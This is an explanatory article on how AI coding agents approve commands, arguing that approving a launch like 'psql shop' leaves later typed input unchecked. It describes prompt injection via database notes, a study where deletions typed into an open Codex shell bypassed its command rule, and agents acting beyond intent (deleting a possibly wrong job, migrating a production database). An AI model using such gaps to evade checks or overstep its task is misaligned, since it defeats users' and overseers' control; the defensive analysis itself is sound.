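# Approval controls for AI coding agents that type into running programs

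## How coding agents run programs and ask for permission

An AI coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. It chooses each step based on the results of the last. Because a wrong command can destroy work or leak secrets, most agents have approval controls, which are rules for which actions can run immediately and which first need approval from a person or a second model. An approval usually covers a command, the line of text that starts a program. However, some programs do very little when they start. A database client, for example, opens a connection and waits for input. An agent that can type into the client may then read or delete records for as long as it stays open. Approving the command that opened the client does not by itself determine what the agent is allowed to type into it later.

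### The path of a command

Developers call the software around the model the harness. Anthropic, for example, describes Claude as the model and Claude Code, its coding agent, as the harness, which supplies file access, permission checks, a way to run shell commands and the loop that chains actions together. (A shell is the program that reads typed commands and starts other programs.) The model produces only text, so when a task requires an action on the machine, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to perform that action.

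In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) follows such a request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's message and descriptions of the available tools. One of these, `shell`, takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. The model calls `shell` with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, adds the call and its output to the conversation, with the output labeled by the call's identifier, and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model replies to the user instead of making another tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before it replies.

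The harness checks permission before it runs a call, while the call is still only data in its memory and has changed nothing on the machine. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code bases its decision on the command string and, in one mode, also on a separate model's judgement of whether the command is safe. Users can add their own rules to deny, ask and allow lists. The harness checks the lists in that order, according to the University of Vermont's guidance on the product, so a command that matches both a deny rule and an allow rule does not run.

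If the call passes, the harness has the operating system start a process, which is a running copy of the program. The process normally runs under the developer's user account, so it can open any file the developer can. `cat README.md` prints the contents of `README.md` and exits, and the harness collects the output for the model. The command string contains both the program and the one thing it will do, so anyone who approves it has seen everything they are approving.

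### Programs that wait

Every process also has a standard input, a channel from which it can read text while it runs. The command `cat README.md` doesn't read from it. An interactive program mainly runs in a loop, reading an input, acting on it and waiting for the next. If the inputs are code and the program prints the result of each, programmers call it a REPL, short for read-eval-print loop. Typing `python` with no file name starts one. Shells and database clients work in much the same way.

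psql, the command-line client for the PostgreSQL database, can run either way. With the option `-c`, it takes its instruction from the command line. For example, `psql -c "SELECT current_time"`, from Packt's *Using the psql query and scripting tool*, prints the time and exits. The command `psql shop` instead connects to the database `shop`, shows a prompt and waits for someone to type. This launch command contains the database's name but no instruction about what to do with it.

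A harness commonly uses a pseudo-terminal, or PTY, to type into a waiting program. Terminals were once physical devices with a keyboard and a screen, and a PTY is the operating system's imitation of one. The interactive program runs at one end and behaves as though a person were at the keyboard, while software at the other end writes the keystrokes and reads whatever would appear on the screen. *Full Terminal Use* describes how the agent in Warp, a terminal application, reads the live contents of the terminal and writes to the PTY in programs that include psql, Python, text editors and debuggers. A developer can also start the program first and bring the agent in afterwards, so the agent never proposes a launch command.

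Interactive programs keep state between inputs. A Python prompt keeps its variables, a shell stays in its current directory, and psql stays logged in. A running program's authority is everything it can do with its user account, credentials and open connections, and each new input can use all of it. This authority starts out broad. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says the agent can run any command in the terminal that the developer could. For psql, the database server separately controls what the logged-in database account may read or change, regardless of what the developer's local account allows.

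### Asking and confining

An approval policy and a sandbox both limit an agent's tool calls. The approval policy determines when the agent must stop and wait for a decision. The sandbox uses operating-system restrictions to limit which files and network resources a running program, and any programs it starts, can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* makes the same distinction, with the sandbox limiting what Codex can technically do and the approval policy determining when it has to ask.

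The user approves an action before it runs, based on a description, so the approval is only as good as that description. A sandbox restricts the process while it runs, so, as Anthropic points out, it holds even if a permitted command does more than its name suggests. But a sandbox does not check whether an action is what the user wanted. If a program may write to the project folder, the operating system will let it overwrite the wrong file there as well as the right one.

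Sandbox limits vary by product. By default, Codex lets commands write only within the current workspace and gives them no network access. Claude Code's sandbox, when switched on, also limits writes to the working directory and starts with no approved network addresses. But it lets commands read nearly everything on the computer, including files of passwords and keys, unless the user blocks their paths.

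The two controls often work together. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes how Codex works without asking while it stays inside the sandbox and requests approval when a task has to go outside it. A request to run something outside the sandbox is called an escalation. Claude Code has a similar mode in which sandboxed commands run without a prompt. If the sandbox causes a command to fail, the model may retry it outside, where the ordinary permission rules apply. Developers can also set the two controls independently. In Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code, according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, a user can turn off every approval prompt and still keep the sandbox on terminal commands. A sandbox may also cover only some of an agent's tools. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers its own shell tool, while tools from outside providers have to enforce their own limits.

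An approval policy also has to set who approves each action. For a long time the developer did this through an on-screen prompt. Now a reviewer model can do it instead, using a separate model call to allow or deny the proposed action. Anthropic calls its version auto mode, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the default for most individual and team subscribers from August of that year. In newer releases, interactive sessions in the terminal and Visual Studio Code start in auto mode on every plan. Codex offers automatic review as an option, but its reviewer sees only requests that already needed approval, so it doesn't check actions that stay inside the sandbox.

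Approvals differ in how long they last. Visual Studio Code lets the user allow a terminal command once, for the rest of the session, or always, and "always" still applies after a restart. An approval that also covers later actions is a standing grant. It can cover more than the action that prompted it. For example, a user who approves the prefix `npm run build` also approves it with other arguments. Standing grants save a lot of clicking, and people want that. Anthropic reported that 62% of Claude Code's users had either used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

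### Mistakes and planted instructions

There are two main reasons to accept these controls, and the first is that agents make honest mistakes. An agent may misjudge what its action will affect, or it may understand the task but go further than the user would have agreed to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* treats these as separate categories and calls the second overeager behaviour, but in both the agent is trying to do what the user asked. One user told an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent searched the running jobs and tried to delete the one with the closest name, which could have belonged to somebody else. In another case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a production database, the live system that a business depends on.

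The other reason is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in a file, web page or program output as instructions. The loop that Bolin describes makes this possible because program output goes into the same prompt as the user's request, and the model has to work out which to obey. The injected instructions can also come from a database. If a shop lets customers attach a note to an order, an attacker can write instructions in the note, and an agent that displays the order in psql will read them.

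Mistaken commands and planted instructions pose different problems for the design of controls. Nobody tries to make a mistaken command look harmless, but an attacker who knows how an agent's approvals work can word a planted instruction to get past them. Anthropic adds another possible cause of unwanted actions, a misaligned model pursuing its own goal, and says the action should be blocked in every case.

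### An example session in psql

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an agent to clear out the orders placed before 2020. The shop's database runs on a server elsewhere, and the developer's database account may read and delete orders. The agent starts psql and sends it six inputs, each through a further tool call:

```
psql shop

\d orders
SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE placed_on < '2020-01-01';
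BEGIN;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE placed_on < '2020-01-01';
COMMIT;
\q
```

PostgreSQL keeps its data in tables. In the table `orders`, each row is one order, and each column holds one kind of fact about it, such as the date or the customer. The input `\d orders` displays the table's definition, where the agent can find the name of the date column. It is one of psql's own commands, which start with a backslash. O'Reilly's *Viewing Table Descriptions* notes that these commands are not part of SQL, the language used to query databases.

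The `SELECT` statement is SQL. It counts the rows dated before 1 January 2020 and prints a single number, say 4,120, without changing the table. psql ordinarily sends a statement to the server only when it reaches a semicolon. A line break is not enough, as PostgreSQL's manual warns, so a statement can arrive in several pieces and take effect only when the last one arrives.

`BEGIN` opens a transaction, a group of statements that take effect together or not at all. Without it, according to PostgreSQL's manual page for *BEGIN*, the server commits each statement as soon as it succeeds, making its changes permanent. After `BEGIN`, the server commits the changes only when the agent sends `COMMIT`, and the agent can send `ROLLBACK` to cancel them instead. `BEGIN` alone does not change any orders.

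The fourth input deletes the old orders. The condition after `WHERE` selects the same rows as in the count, so psql should report 4,120 deletions. Without a `WHERE` clause, according to the manual page for PostgreSQL's *DELETE*, the command removes every row and leaves a valid but empty table. The agent can still undo the deletion at this point because the transaction is open. Other users of the database still see the old orders, and a `ROLLBACK` would make PostgreSQL cancel all the updates made so far. Quitting psql now would have the same result, since the server discards an uncommitted transaction.

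`COMMIT` ends that possibility and makes the loss of 4,120 rows permanent, though nothing in the command refers to orders or deletion. No later SQL command can reverse it, so the shop would have to restore the orders from a backup, if it has one. Claude Code can undo its own file edits because it saves a copy of each file before changing it, but Anthropic notes that it cannot do this for databases and other remote systems.

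With `\q` psql quits. The process exits and its connection to the server closes, which leaves the agent with nothing more to type into.

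## Why approving a command does not cover later input

The psql session had one launch command, `psql shop`, and six inputs. Most coding agents let users write rules about launch commands, but even elaborate rules can't check the six inputs, because the rules are applied before the agent sends any input.

### How launch rules match a command

A launch rule pairs a pattern with a decision, such as run, ask or refuse. The simplest pattern is the full text of one command. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code rule without an asterisk matches exactly one command, so a rule for `npm test` does not match `npm test` with an extra option. Exact rules are safe but tedious, since the user has to approve every small variation.

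A prefix rule fixes the start of a command and leaves the rest open. OpenAI's *Rules* says that Codex compares the rule's pattern with the command's list of arguments. The pattern `["gh", "pr", "view"]` covers commands that display a proposed code change on GitHub. It matches `gh pr view 7888`, with or without further options at the end, but not `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, because an option comes between `pr` and `view`. A rule can allow the command, prompt the user or forbid it, and when several rules match, Codex applies the strictest. An allowed command runs outside the sandbox without a prompt, so an overly broad prefix removes both controls.

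Regular expressions, a notation for describing patterns in text, are more flexible. Zed, a code editor with a built-in agent, matches them against the whole command string. Zed's *Tool Permissions* gives the example `^cargo\s+(build|test|check)`, which allows three subcommands of Rust's build tool. The `^` means the match must begin at the start of the command. Deny patterns take priority over ask patterns, which take priority over allow patterns. Visual Studio Code accepts plain command names as well as regular expressions, and the user sets each to true or false. A false rule prompts the user instead of blocking the command, and it normally overrides a true one.

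Shells complicate this by letting several commands share a line. The line `git add . && rm -rf /` records some files for the next commit and then tries to delete everything on the disk. If a harness checked only the start of the line, a rule allowing `git add` would let the whole line through. Codex, Zed and Visual Studio Code therefore split compound commands and check each part. Codex does so only when the script consists of plain words joined by simple operators such as `&&` and `;`. If the script contains variables, wildcards, redirections or loops, Codex treats the entire script as a single invocation of the shell. That invocation cannot match a rule for `git add`, but it would match a rule allowing `bash -lc`, the command that hands a script to the shell, whatever the script contained.

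Shell commands are hard to read correctly. Joshi (2026) argues in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* that a command should run unprompted only if the harness reads every character exactly as the shell will. Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, does not yet meet this standard. Difficult cases include code written inside the command for an interpreter to run, and command names stored in variables. Microsoft warns that Visual Studio Code may overlook parts of a compound command, that it reads two other shells using the grammar for bash, and that obfuscated commands can evade its rules. Microsoft calls terminal auto-approval "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" and recommends a sandbox or container where prompt injection is a concern. Anthropic similarly cautions that a deny rule covers the way Claude usually writes a command but may not match the same program invoked in another form.

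Users also create launch rules by choosing "always allow" at a prompt. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that one of them, OpenCode, asks about the exact command but widens an "always allow" answer to a prefix such as `git commit *`. OpenCode looks up the prefix length in a dictionary of about 130 commands. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show the user everything the grant would allow. If "everything" includes later input, no prompt for `psql shop` could meet that condition.

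### The gap, stated formally

The command `psql shop` is two plain words, and every harness described above can parse it correctly. Better parsing would not help, because the command does not specify what the agent will do in psql.

Let *c* be the launch command and x₁ to xₙ the inputs that follow. Let s₀ be the state at the start, meaning the program's own memory and whatever it can reach, such as the rows in a database. Each input has an effect, which depends on the state when it arrives, and it leaves a new state behind:

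```
effect of input i:     e_i = E(s_(i-1), x_i)
state after input i:   s_i = T(s_(i-1), x_i)

effect of the session: F(c, s_0, x_1, ..., x_n)
verdict of the rule:   L(c), which is allow, ask or deny
```

A session's effect depends on the command that starts it, the starting state and all the inputs, but the approval verdict depends only on the command. Any two sessions that start with the same command therefore get the same verdict, however different their inputs are.

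Suppose the shop's developer is happy to let the agent read the database but doesn't want it to delete anything. In one session, the agent displays the table's definition, counts the old orders and quits. In another, it also deletes them and commits. Both sessions start with `psql shop`. If the rule allows that command, the shop can lose 4,120 orders. If it denies the command, the agent can't count them. If it prompts the developer, the prompt shows `psql shop` in both cases. The developer wants different verdicts for the two sessions, but any function of *c* gives the same verdict for both because the command is the same.

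In the one-shot form of psql, such as `psql -c "SELECT count(*) FROM orders"`, the SQL statement is part of *c* and there are no later inputs, so a rule can tell a count from a deletion. Even without later inputs, the launch command may not show everything that will run. The effect of `python cleanup.py` depends on the contents of `cleanup.py`, which the agent may have edited a minute ago, but a reviewer can open the file before approving the command. When the agent proposes `psql shop`, it may not have decided on its later inputs yet.

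A person who approves the launch has context that the rule lacks. The developer asked the agent to remove old orders, so they can guess roughly what it will type. Relying on this guess protects fairly well against honest mistakes but poorly against prompt injection, because instructions planted in a customer's note reach the agent only when psql displays the order, after the developer has approved the launch.

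*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested which actions in Codex need a second party's consent in practice, and found this gap. Codex has a command rule that recognises forced deletions and, depending on the mode, sends them for review or refuses them. The researchers had the agent start a shell, which Codex allowed without review, and then send a forced deletion command to that shell as input. Codex checked that the shell was still open and could accept input, but did not apply the command rule to the text.

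Chen and colleagues tried eight deletion tasks through an open shell. The five inside the project's workspace succeeded without a reviewer, even in the two modes that would normally have required one. The other three targeted files outside the workspace, and in the same two modes the sandbox blocked them and the agent still needed approval to go further. In Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox, all eight succeeded, although Codex refuses the same command outright when the agent proposes it as a launch. Chen and colleagues reported the finding to OpenAI on 25 September 2026 and note that their report does not mean OpenAI has confirmed it. In the one version of Codex they tested, the launch rule did not apply to commands typed into an open shell, but the sandbox, where enabled, still restricted what the shell could do.

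### Why a single input can be ambiguous

Checking each input as well as the launch command helps, since a reviewer who sees the `DELETE` statement can tell which table it affects and which rows it selects. But a rule that looks at one input at a time has a similar weakness to a launch rule, because it gives the same decision for the same text regardless of the program's state.

The effect of `COMMIT` depends on what the agent sent before it. If the agent sent `BEGIN` and then only counted some rows, `COMMIT` changes nothing, but if it sent `BEGIN` and then deleted 4,120 orders, `COMMIT` makes the deletion permanent. A rule that always asks about `COMMIT` will often interrupt the developer for no reason, and a rule that never asks will let the deletion become permanent without approval. The effect of `DELETE` also depends on earlier input, because the deletion is final at once unless a `BEGIN`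 came before it.

The effect of `ROLLBACK` also depends on what is pending, though it looks safer because it would save the orders in the shop's session. In another of their tests, Chen and colleagues gave Codex's reviewer model read-only access to files and an open PostgreSQL connection with uncommitted changes. The reviewer sent `ROLLBACK` over that connection, and the pending changes disappeared. It did this without writing to a file or opening a new network connection, so the read-only label on its file access gave little indication of what it could do to the database.

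In other programs, the effect of an input also depends on earlier inputs. At a Python prompt, `cleanup()` runs whatever function the agent last defined under that name. In a shell, `rm -r build` deletes the `build` folder in the current directory, which an earlier `cd` may have changed. psql waits for a semicolon before running a statement, so the input that triggers a deletion may be just a semicolon.

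A rule for input *i* must therefore depend on the earlier inputs or the state they have produced. *Agenra* (2026) applies this idea to an agent's tool calls. Its monitor checks each call against the current state of the task and uses up the approval before the tool runs, so the agent cannot use the same approval twice. The monitor does not check whether the person was right to give the approval. Monitoring tool calls is also easier than monitoring a Python prompt, because tool calls are structured requests and the application supplies a contract for the task. To follow a Python session equally closely, a harness would have to track the contents of the program's variables and functions.

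The history of one session may still be incomplete, because changes by other users of the database also affect what the agent's next statement will do. If a colleague imports old records after the agent has counted 4,120 orders, the agent's `DELETE` will remove the imported records too.

### What different programs allow

How much an approval leaves uncovered depends on what the program's input can express and what permissions the program has. These vary separately. An ordinary shell and an administrator's shell accept the same commands, but the administrator's shell can do far more damage with them.

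| Program | What its input can express | Authority behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Python prompt | Any computation, including changing files, using the network and starting other programs | The developer's account on the local machine |
| Database client such as psql | Database queries and changes, plus the client's own commands | The database account on the server, and the developer's account for anything the client does locally |
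| SSH session | Usually anything the shell on the remote machine accepts | The account on the remote machine |
| Root shell | Any shell command | Administrator control of the whole machine |
| Installer with a yes/no question | Yes or no | Whatever account runs the installer |

Input to a Python prompt is hard to screen by looking for dangerous words, because there are countless ways to write Python code that deletes a file. SQL is easier to review because a simple statement names both the action and the table. But psql also accepts its own commands, one of which can run a shell command on the developer's computer.

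SSH connects to a shell on another computer. The approver can see from the server's name in the `ssh` command which machine the agent wants to reach. This can matter a great deal, since most developers would let an agent into a disposable test server more readily than into a production server. Everything the agent types after connecting takes effect on that machine, with the remote account's files and permissions.

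Administrators knew about this gap in root shells, which have the broadest authority, well before coding agents existed. On Linux, putting `sudo` in front of a command runs it as root, the administrator account. The administrator decides in advance which commands each user may run this way, so sudo is a launch-approval system. Debian's copy of the sudo manual warns that if a user opens a shell with `sudo sh`, sudo's policy does not apply to the commands typed into that shell. The same is true of programs that can run shell commands, including most text editors. By default, sudo does not log these later commands either, although an administrator can have it record the session's input and output. The manual advises checking whether a permitted program would accidentally give the user a root shell.

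At the other extreme, some programs ask a fixed question. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that automatically confirms the prompts of two JavaScript tools, `npm init`, which sets up a new project, and `npx`, which can download and run a package. When a program asks one yes/no question, only two sessions are possible, and a person can consider both before starting it. Launch approval is adequate if the approver would accept every sequence of inputs the program might receive. This is easy to judge for a yes/no question, but for Python or a shell it means accepting anything the program has permission to do.

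A program that accepts only a few answers can still do harm. Answering yes to `npx` may run code that the developer has never seen. But the package name is in the launch command, so the developer can look into the package beforehand, and the answer adds little to what the command shows.

### Complete mediation

Complete mediation, a computer security principle that applies here, requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They also advised designers to be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check.

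A harness that checks only the launch command relies on the remembered result of that check. It checks `psql shop` once, then passes on every statement as though that approval covered it. Saltzer and Schroeder were concerned that authority might change after a check and leave the remembered result out of date. In the psql session, nobody's authority changes, but the harness treats permission to open the client as permission to delete orders.

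Other parts of the system do check each action. The database server checks every statement against the permissions of the database account, and the operating system checks every file that a Python prompt tries to open. But both check the developer's permissions, because the agent uses the developer's accounts. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that complete mediation depends on a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Here, the server receives the same `DELETE` whether the developer or the agent typed it. The approval policy is meant to treat the two differently, but if it requires approval only at launch, it cannot do so for anything typed afterward.

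*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) restates the principle for AI agents. It says mediation is complete only if the agent cannot act without going through the check, and it counts the model, the code that drives it and any process they start as part of the agent. That includes a running psql client, so checking only the command that starts psql leaves most of the agent's actions unchecked.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. They recommended reviewing any design that violates one to see whether the problem matters. A developer whose database holds only test data might reasonably decide that it doesn't.

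This gap differs from a time-of-check to time-of-use race, in which something changes between a check and the action that relies on it. The colleague who imports old records creates such a race, because the agent's count was correct when the agent made it but wrong by the time it deleted the rows. sudo's file-editing mode guards against another race, which could let a user overwrite an arbitrary file. By default, it refuses to edit a file if the user can write to any folder above it.

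Designers can prevent a race by combining the check and the action into one step, or by stopping anyone from changing the object in between. Neither measure would help with `psql shop`, because the launch command never changes. Even if the harness started the client the instant the developer approved it and rechecked the command before every input, it would get the same result each time. The harness needs to check the input, which does not exist yet when the developer approves the launch.

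### Broad prefixes and lists of risky programs

People often make launch rules much broader than they need to be. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, April 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of Codex users at OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with the word `python`, though it gives no exact share. One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its approvals and sandbox switched off.

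They attribute such rules to frustration, since many of the requests to leave the sandbox are for routine network calls or simple Python scripts. One broad rule stops the prompts. These users work at the company that makes Codex, so they probably understand it better than most people do, and users elsewhere are unlikely to be less tempted to write such rules.

The rule covers ordinary scripts regardless of what they contain. It also matches `python` on its own, which opens a Python prompt. Codex runs allowed commands outside the sandbox, so the prompt and all the code the agent later types into it run unsandboxed. Neither the approval policy nor the sandbox then limits what that code does with the developer's account.

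A partial remedy is to require approval before certain programs start, whatever else the user has allowed. Warp does this with a denylist of regular expressions that match commands needing approval. Warp's *Profiles & Permissions* gives file deletion, downloads and `eval`, which runs text as shell code, as examples from the default list. According to Warp, the default list in its command-line agent also covers `ssh` and shells. The denylist applies even when the user has chosen a setting that allows all commands. Warp's auto-approve mode bypasses the user's denylist unless the user changes a setting, but it never bypasses rules that a team's administrators enforce.

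A denylist can also miss risky commands. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred listing what a program may do to listing what it may not, because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something and get noticed, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, possibly unnoticed. Warp describes its default list as covering `ssh`, shells and "other risky command patterns" but does not name Python. A user who wants a prompt before every interpreter should check the list and add any that are missing. In the command-line agent, the user should extend the default list, since a new list replaces it entirely.

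Even a complete denylist is still a launch rule. It changes L(*c*) from "allow" to "ask" for certain commands, but L still depends only on *c*. The prompt is still useful because it shows the developer that the agent is about to open a session on a particular server. The developer can then refuse, ask the agent for a one-shot command instead, or decide to watch what happens next. If the developer approves, the agent gets a remote shell, and the denylist entry for `ssh` no longer affects what the agent may type there.

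## What current agents check when they type into a running program

An agent types into a running program by making a tool call, just as it does to start one, so a harness could check typed input at the same point where it checks launch commands. OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub have built tools that let an agent type, but they explain their rules for launch commands in much more detail than their rules for input, and in some places state no rule for input at all.

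### Starting a program and typing into it

Harnesses usually have separate tools for starting a program and typing into it. The first takes a command and returns an identifier for the program. The second takes that identifier and the text to type. In GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, `bash` executes commands and `write_bash` sends input to a shell session that is already open. GitHub's *Command-line commands* also includes tools for reading a session's output, listing open sessions and ending a session.

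In outline, a harness that checks only launch commands works like this:

```
start(command):    apply the approval rules to the command
                   start the program
                   return an identifier

send(id, text):    find the program with this identifier
                   type the text into it
```

`start` checks the rules, but `send` does not. To delete the shop's old orders, the agent calls `start` once, with `psql shop`, and `send` six times. By approving the launch, the developer in effect approves everything the agent sends until psql exits, even if the developer chose to allow the command only once.

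Copying the same check into `send` would not be enough, because launch rules describe shell commands. A rule that requires approval for `rm` makes sense for text going to a shell, but at a Python prompt `rm` could be a variable name, and no rule about shell commands would match the SQL statement `COMMIT`. The harness would have to determine which program will read the text. It can look up the command it launched under that identifier, but a different program may now be reading the input. If the agent opened a local shell and then typed an `ssh` command into it, the next input goes to a shell on another machine. `send` also passes on characters rather than whole statements, so one call may contain half a statement or twenty.

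Copilot CLI lets a user allow or deny actions with patterns such as `shell(git push)`, in which the word before the bracket names a kind of action. GitHub lists kinds for shell commands, file reads, file changes, web addresses, the agent's memory and tools from outside servers, but none for input to an open session. The `write` kind covers files, despite its resemblance to `write_bash`. A user who denies `shell(git push)` therefore can't tell from the list whether Copilot CLI would also refuse to type `git push` into a shell it had already opened.

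### Codex

Unified exec, a Codex feature that lets the agent type into running programs, began as a single tool for both jobs. A change to Codex's open-source code, *Unified execution (#3288)*, added `unified_exec`, which launched a command if the model gave no session identifier and typed into the existing session if it gave one. A later change, *chore: align unified_exec (#5442)*, replaced it with `exec_command` and `write_stdin`. For the shop's database, the launch and the final commit would look like this:

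```
exec_command   {"cmd": "psql shop"}
               returns session_id 7, because psql is still running

write_stdin    {"session_id": 7, "chars": "COMMIT;\n"}
               returns psql's latest output
```

The `\n` is a line break, equivalent to pressing Enter. In both calls the model can also set how long to wait for output and how much of it to return. If the model leaves `chars` empty, Codex types nothing and only checks for new output.

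In that version, Codex passed the model's request and the context of the current session and turn to the code behind `exec_command`. It passed only the identifier, the text and the two output settings to the code behind `write_stdin`. In another change, *Don't request approval for safe commands in unified exec (#6380)*, the launch check used the approval policy, the sandbox policy, the command and whether the agent had asked for extra permissions. The check exempted commands that Codex already classed as safe. It had no parameter for text typed later, and its name in the code refers to initial approval.

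OpenAI may have rewritten this code since, but Chen and colleagues' deletion tests found the same gap in the version they used.

Codex's developers made typed input easier to see. *feat: better UI for unified_exec (#6515)* added a field for the typed text to the command events sent to the interface. A developer watching the interface might notice the `DELETE` statement in time to stop the agent before `COMMIT`. However, these events only report actions, and the agent does not have to wait for a reply.

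Codex also has an exec server, which starts and controls processes for other parts of the software. *codex-exec-server* (2026), its reference page as of April, describes a similar pair of calls. `process/start` takes an identifier, the command with its arguments, a working directory, environment variables, and settings that determine whether the process can receive input. `process/write` takes the identifier and the text in base64, which represents any data as plain characters, so `COMMIT;` and its line break become `Q09NTUlUOwo=`. The server rejects the text if the process doesn't exist or can't receive input. Neither call has an approval field.

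Each request to the exec server to read, write or delete a file can carry its own sandbox policy, such as read-only, which the server applies when it carries out the request. For typed input, by contrast, the harness has to make any approval decision before it calls `process/write`. This is reasonable, since a low-level component is a poor place to ask a user questions, but it means the exec server won't catch an input that the harness failed to check.

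According to OpenAI, Codex by default asks for approval before it edits files outside the workspace or runs commands that need the network. The shop's database is on another machine, so Codex has to ask before psql can connect. If the developer lets psql run outside the sandbox, it stays outside until it exits, and neither condition gives Codex a reason to ask again about the six inputs. OpenAI says that Codex doesn't stop for approval if the approval policy is set to `never`.

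A user who wants a stricter rule might try a hook, a script that Codex runs at a fixed point in its loop. A `PreToolUse` hook runs before a tool call and can deny it, but it may not catch text typed into a running program. OpenAI's *Hooks* says these hooks intercept only simple shell calls so far and that interception is "incomplete" for unified exec, but it doesn't specify which calls they miss. It says the script receives the command for shell calls, and it lists no separate field for typed text.

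Hooks also can't make Codex ask the user about an input. OpenAI has defined an "ask" answer for `PreToolUse`, but Codex does not support it yet. If a script returns "ask", Codex reports an error and goes ahead with the tool call, so a script written to be cautious could let every call through. The `PermissionRequest` hook can answer an approval request on the user's behalf, but it runs only when Codex was about to ask anyway. `PostToolUse` runs after the call and cannot undo its effects. In the shop's session, if Codex intercepted the deletion call, this hook might report the deletion before the agent commits it, but it could not reverse the commit.

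The remaining control is to close the program. The exec server terminates its processes when the connection that started them closes. OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, a guide for developers who build Codex into other applications, also describes an experimental call that stops all of a conversation's background terminals. Closing psql after each task would at least keep the agent from using the same login for the next task.

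### Visual Studio Code

Until April 2026, the agent in Visual Studio Code could read the output of a background terminal but could not type into it. When a command took too long, the harness stopped waiting and moved the terminal to the background, where the agent could no longer answer a prompt. Version 1.115, released on 8 April, added the `send_to_terminal` tool, which lets the agent type into background terminals. Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.115* (2026) gives the example of an SSH connection that times out at a password prompt, which the agent can now answer to finish connecting.

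The same release added an experimental setting that notifies the agent when a background command finishes or needs input. The agent no longer has to keep checking the terminal, and a program can receive input while the developer is doing something else.

A week later, version 1.116 extended `send_to_terminal` to every terminal visible in the editor's terminal panel, including those the developer opened. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Updates Boost AI Agents, Terminal Control and Copilot Workflow* (2026), the agent can read from and type into any of them, including one running a REPL.

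Launch rules work only if the agent proposes the launch. A developer may already have used the terminal to log in to a production server, start an administrator's shell or open psql with a password typed by hand. The harness never checked those commands because the developer ran them. An agent that types into the terminal can use these sessions, including ones it could not have opened itself. For example, it can delete orders through an open psql session even if it doesn't know the database password.

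A sandbox is unlikely to help here. Microsoft says the editor's sandbox restricts the agent's terminal commands, but does not say whether it covers text sent to a terminal the user opened. Operating systems normally apply such restrictions when a process starts, and the user's shell started without them. As a simple precaution, users can keep production logins in a separate terminal application, since `send_to_terminal` reaches only the terminals in the editor's panel.

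#### Confirmation and command rules

Microsoft does not say in its notes for 1.115 whether the user must confirm what `send_to_terminal` types. NT Compatible, a software news site, reported that the tool works "with user confirmation". That would be an important safeguard, but a news summary is weak evidence that it exists, and the wording does not make clear whether the user confirms each input or can approve later ones in advance.

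Microsoft also doesn't say whether a user's terminal rules apply to typed input. Its guide to approvals, as it stood in November 2026, says the editor evaluates each terminal command separately. The guide's examples are all shell commands, such as `mkdir` and `git status`. Even if the editor applied these rules to `send_to_terminal`, they would suit a shell much better than psql or Python. By contrast, Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* says an agent always needs confirmation before it sends a message to another agent session.

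Users who don't want to rely on the unstated default can use the `chat.tools.eligibleForAutoApproval` setting to require manual approval every time a particular tool runs. Microsoft describes the setting for tools in general and doesn't give `send_to_terminal` as an example, but it should work for that tool. The "Allow all" permission level runs every tool call without confirmation, which would include typed input.

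#### Password prompts

Before version 1.116, the editor made extra model calls to work out from the terminal's output whether a program was waiting for an answer. According to Visual Studio Magazine, Microsoft removed that step in 1.116, and the agent now answers through `send_to_terminal` or passes the question to the user through an on-screen form.

It matters who answers a password prompt because the agent can type a password only if the model writes it into a tool call. Unless the model guesses, it must have read the password somewhere first. A developer who types the password straight into the terminal does not have to show it to the model. In Microsoft's SSH example, the agent supplies the input, and Microsoft's notes for 1.115 do not reserve password prompts for the user.

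Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.120* (May 2026) introduced experimental risk badges, which label a terminal command as safe, needing caution or needing careful review, with a one-sentence explanation. The badges appear when the editor asks the user to confirm a command. Microsoft does not mention password prompts or say whether the badges also appear when an agent types into a running program.

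Users are less likely to see questions in Autopilot, a mode in which the agent works until it judges the task complete. Microsoft says Autopilot approves all tool calls and automatically responds to questions that would otherwise hold up the work. This makes it unsuitable for tasks that may produce a password prompt if the user wants to handle such prompts personally.

#### The newer Copilot harness

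Microsoft is moving users from the older Local harness, which it plans to remove in February 2027, to the Copilot harness. According to the November 2026 documentation, sessions in the Copilot harness use a built-in shell tool by default. The controls for the editor's integrated terminal apply to the Local harness and to any configuration that still uses the integrated terminal tool. In its guide to tools, Microsoft does not say whether the new shell tool can type into a running program.

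Launch rules also don't always apply in the Copilot harness. Microsoft warns that the harness can approve read-only or sandboxed commands before it evaluates the user's terminal rules. Those commands run without a prompt even if a rule requires one.

### Agents that cannot type

Some agents can start programs but have no tool for typing into them. Zed's terminal tool, described in *terminal_tool.rs*, runs a "shell one-liner" and returns its output. The agent can't use it to open psql and then send queries in later calls, and if a program stops for input, someone else has to provide it. Before running a command, the tool passes it to a function that determines whether to allow it, deny it or ask the user.

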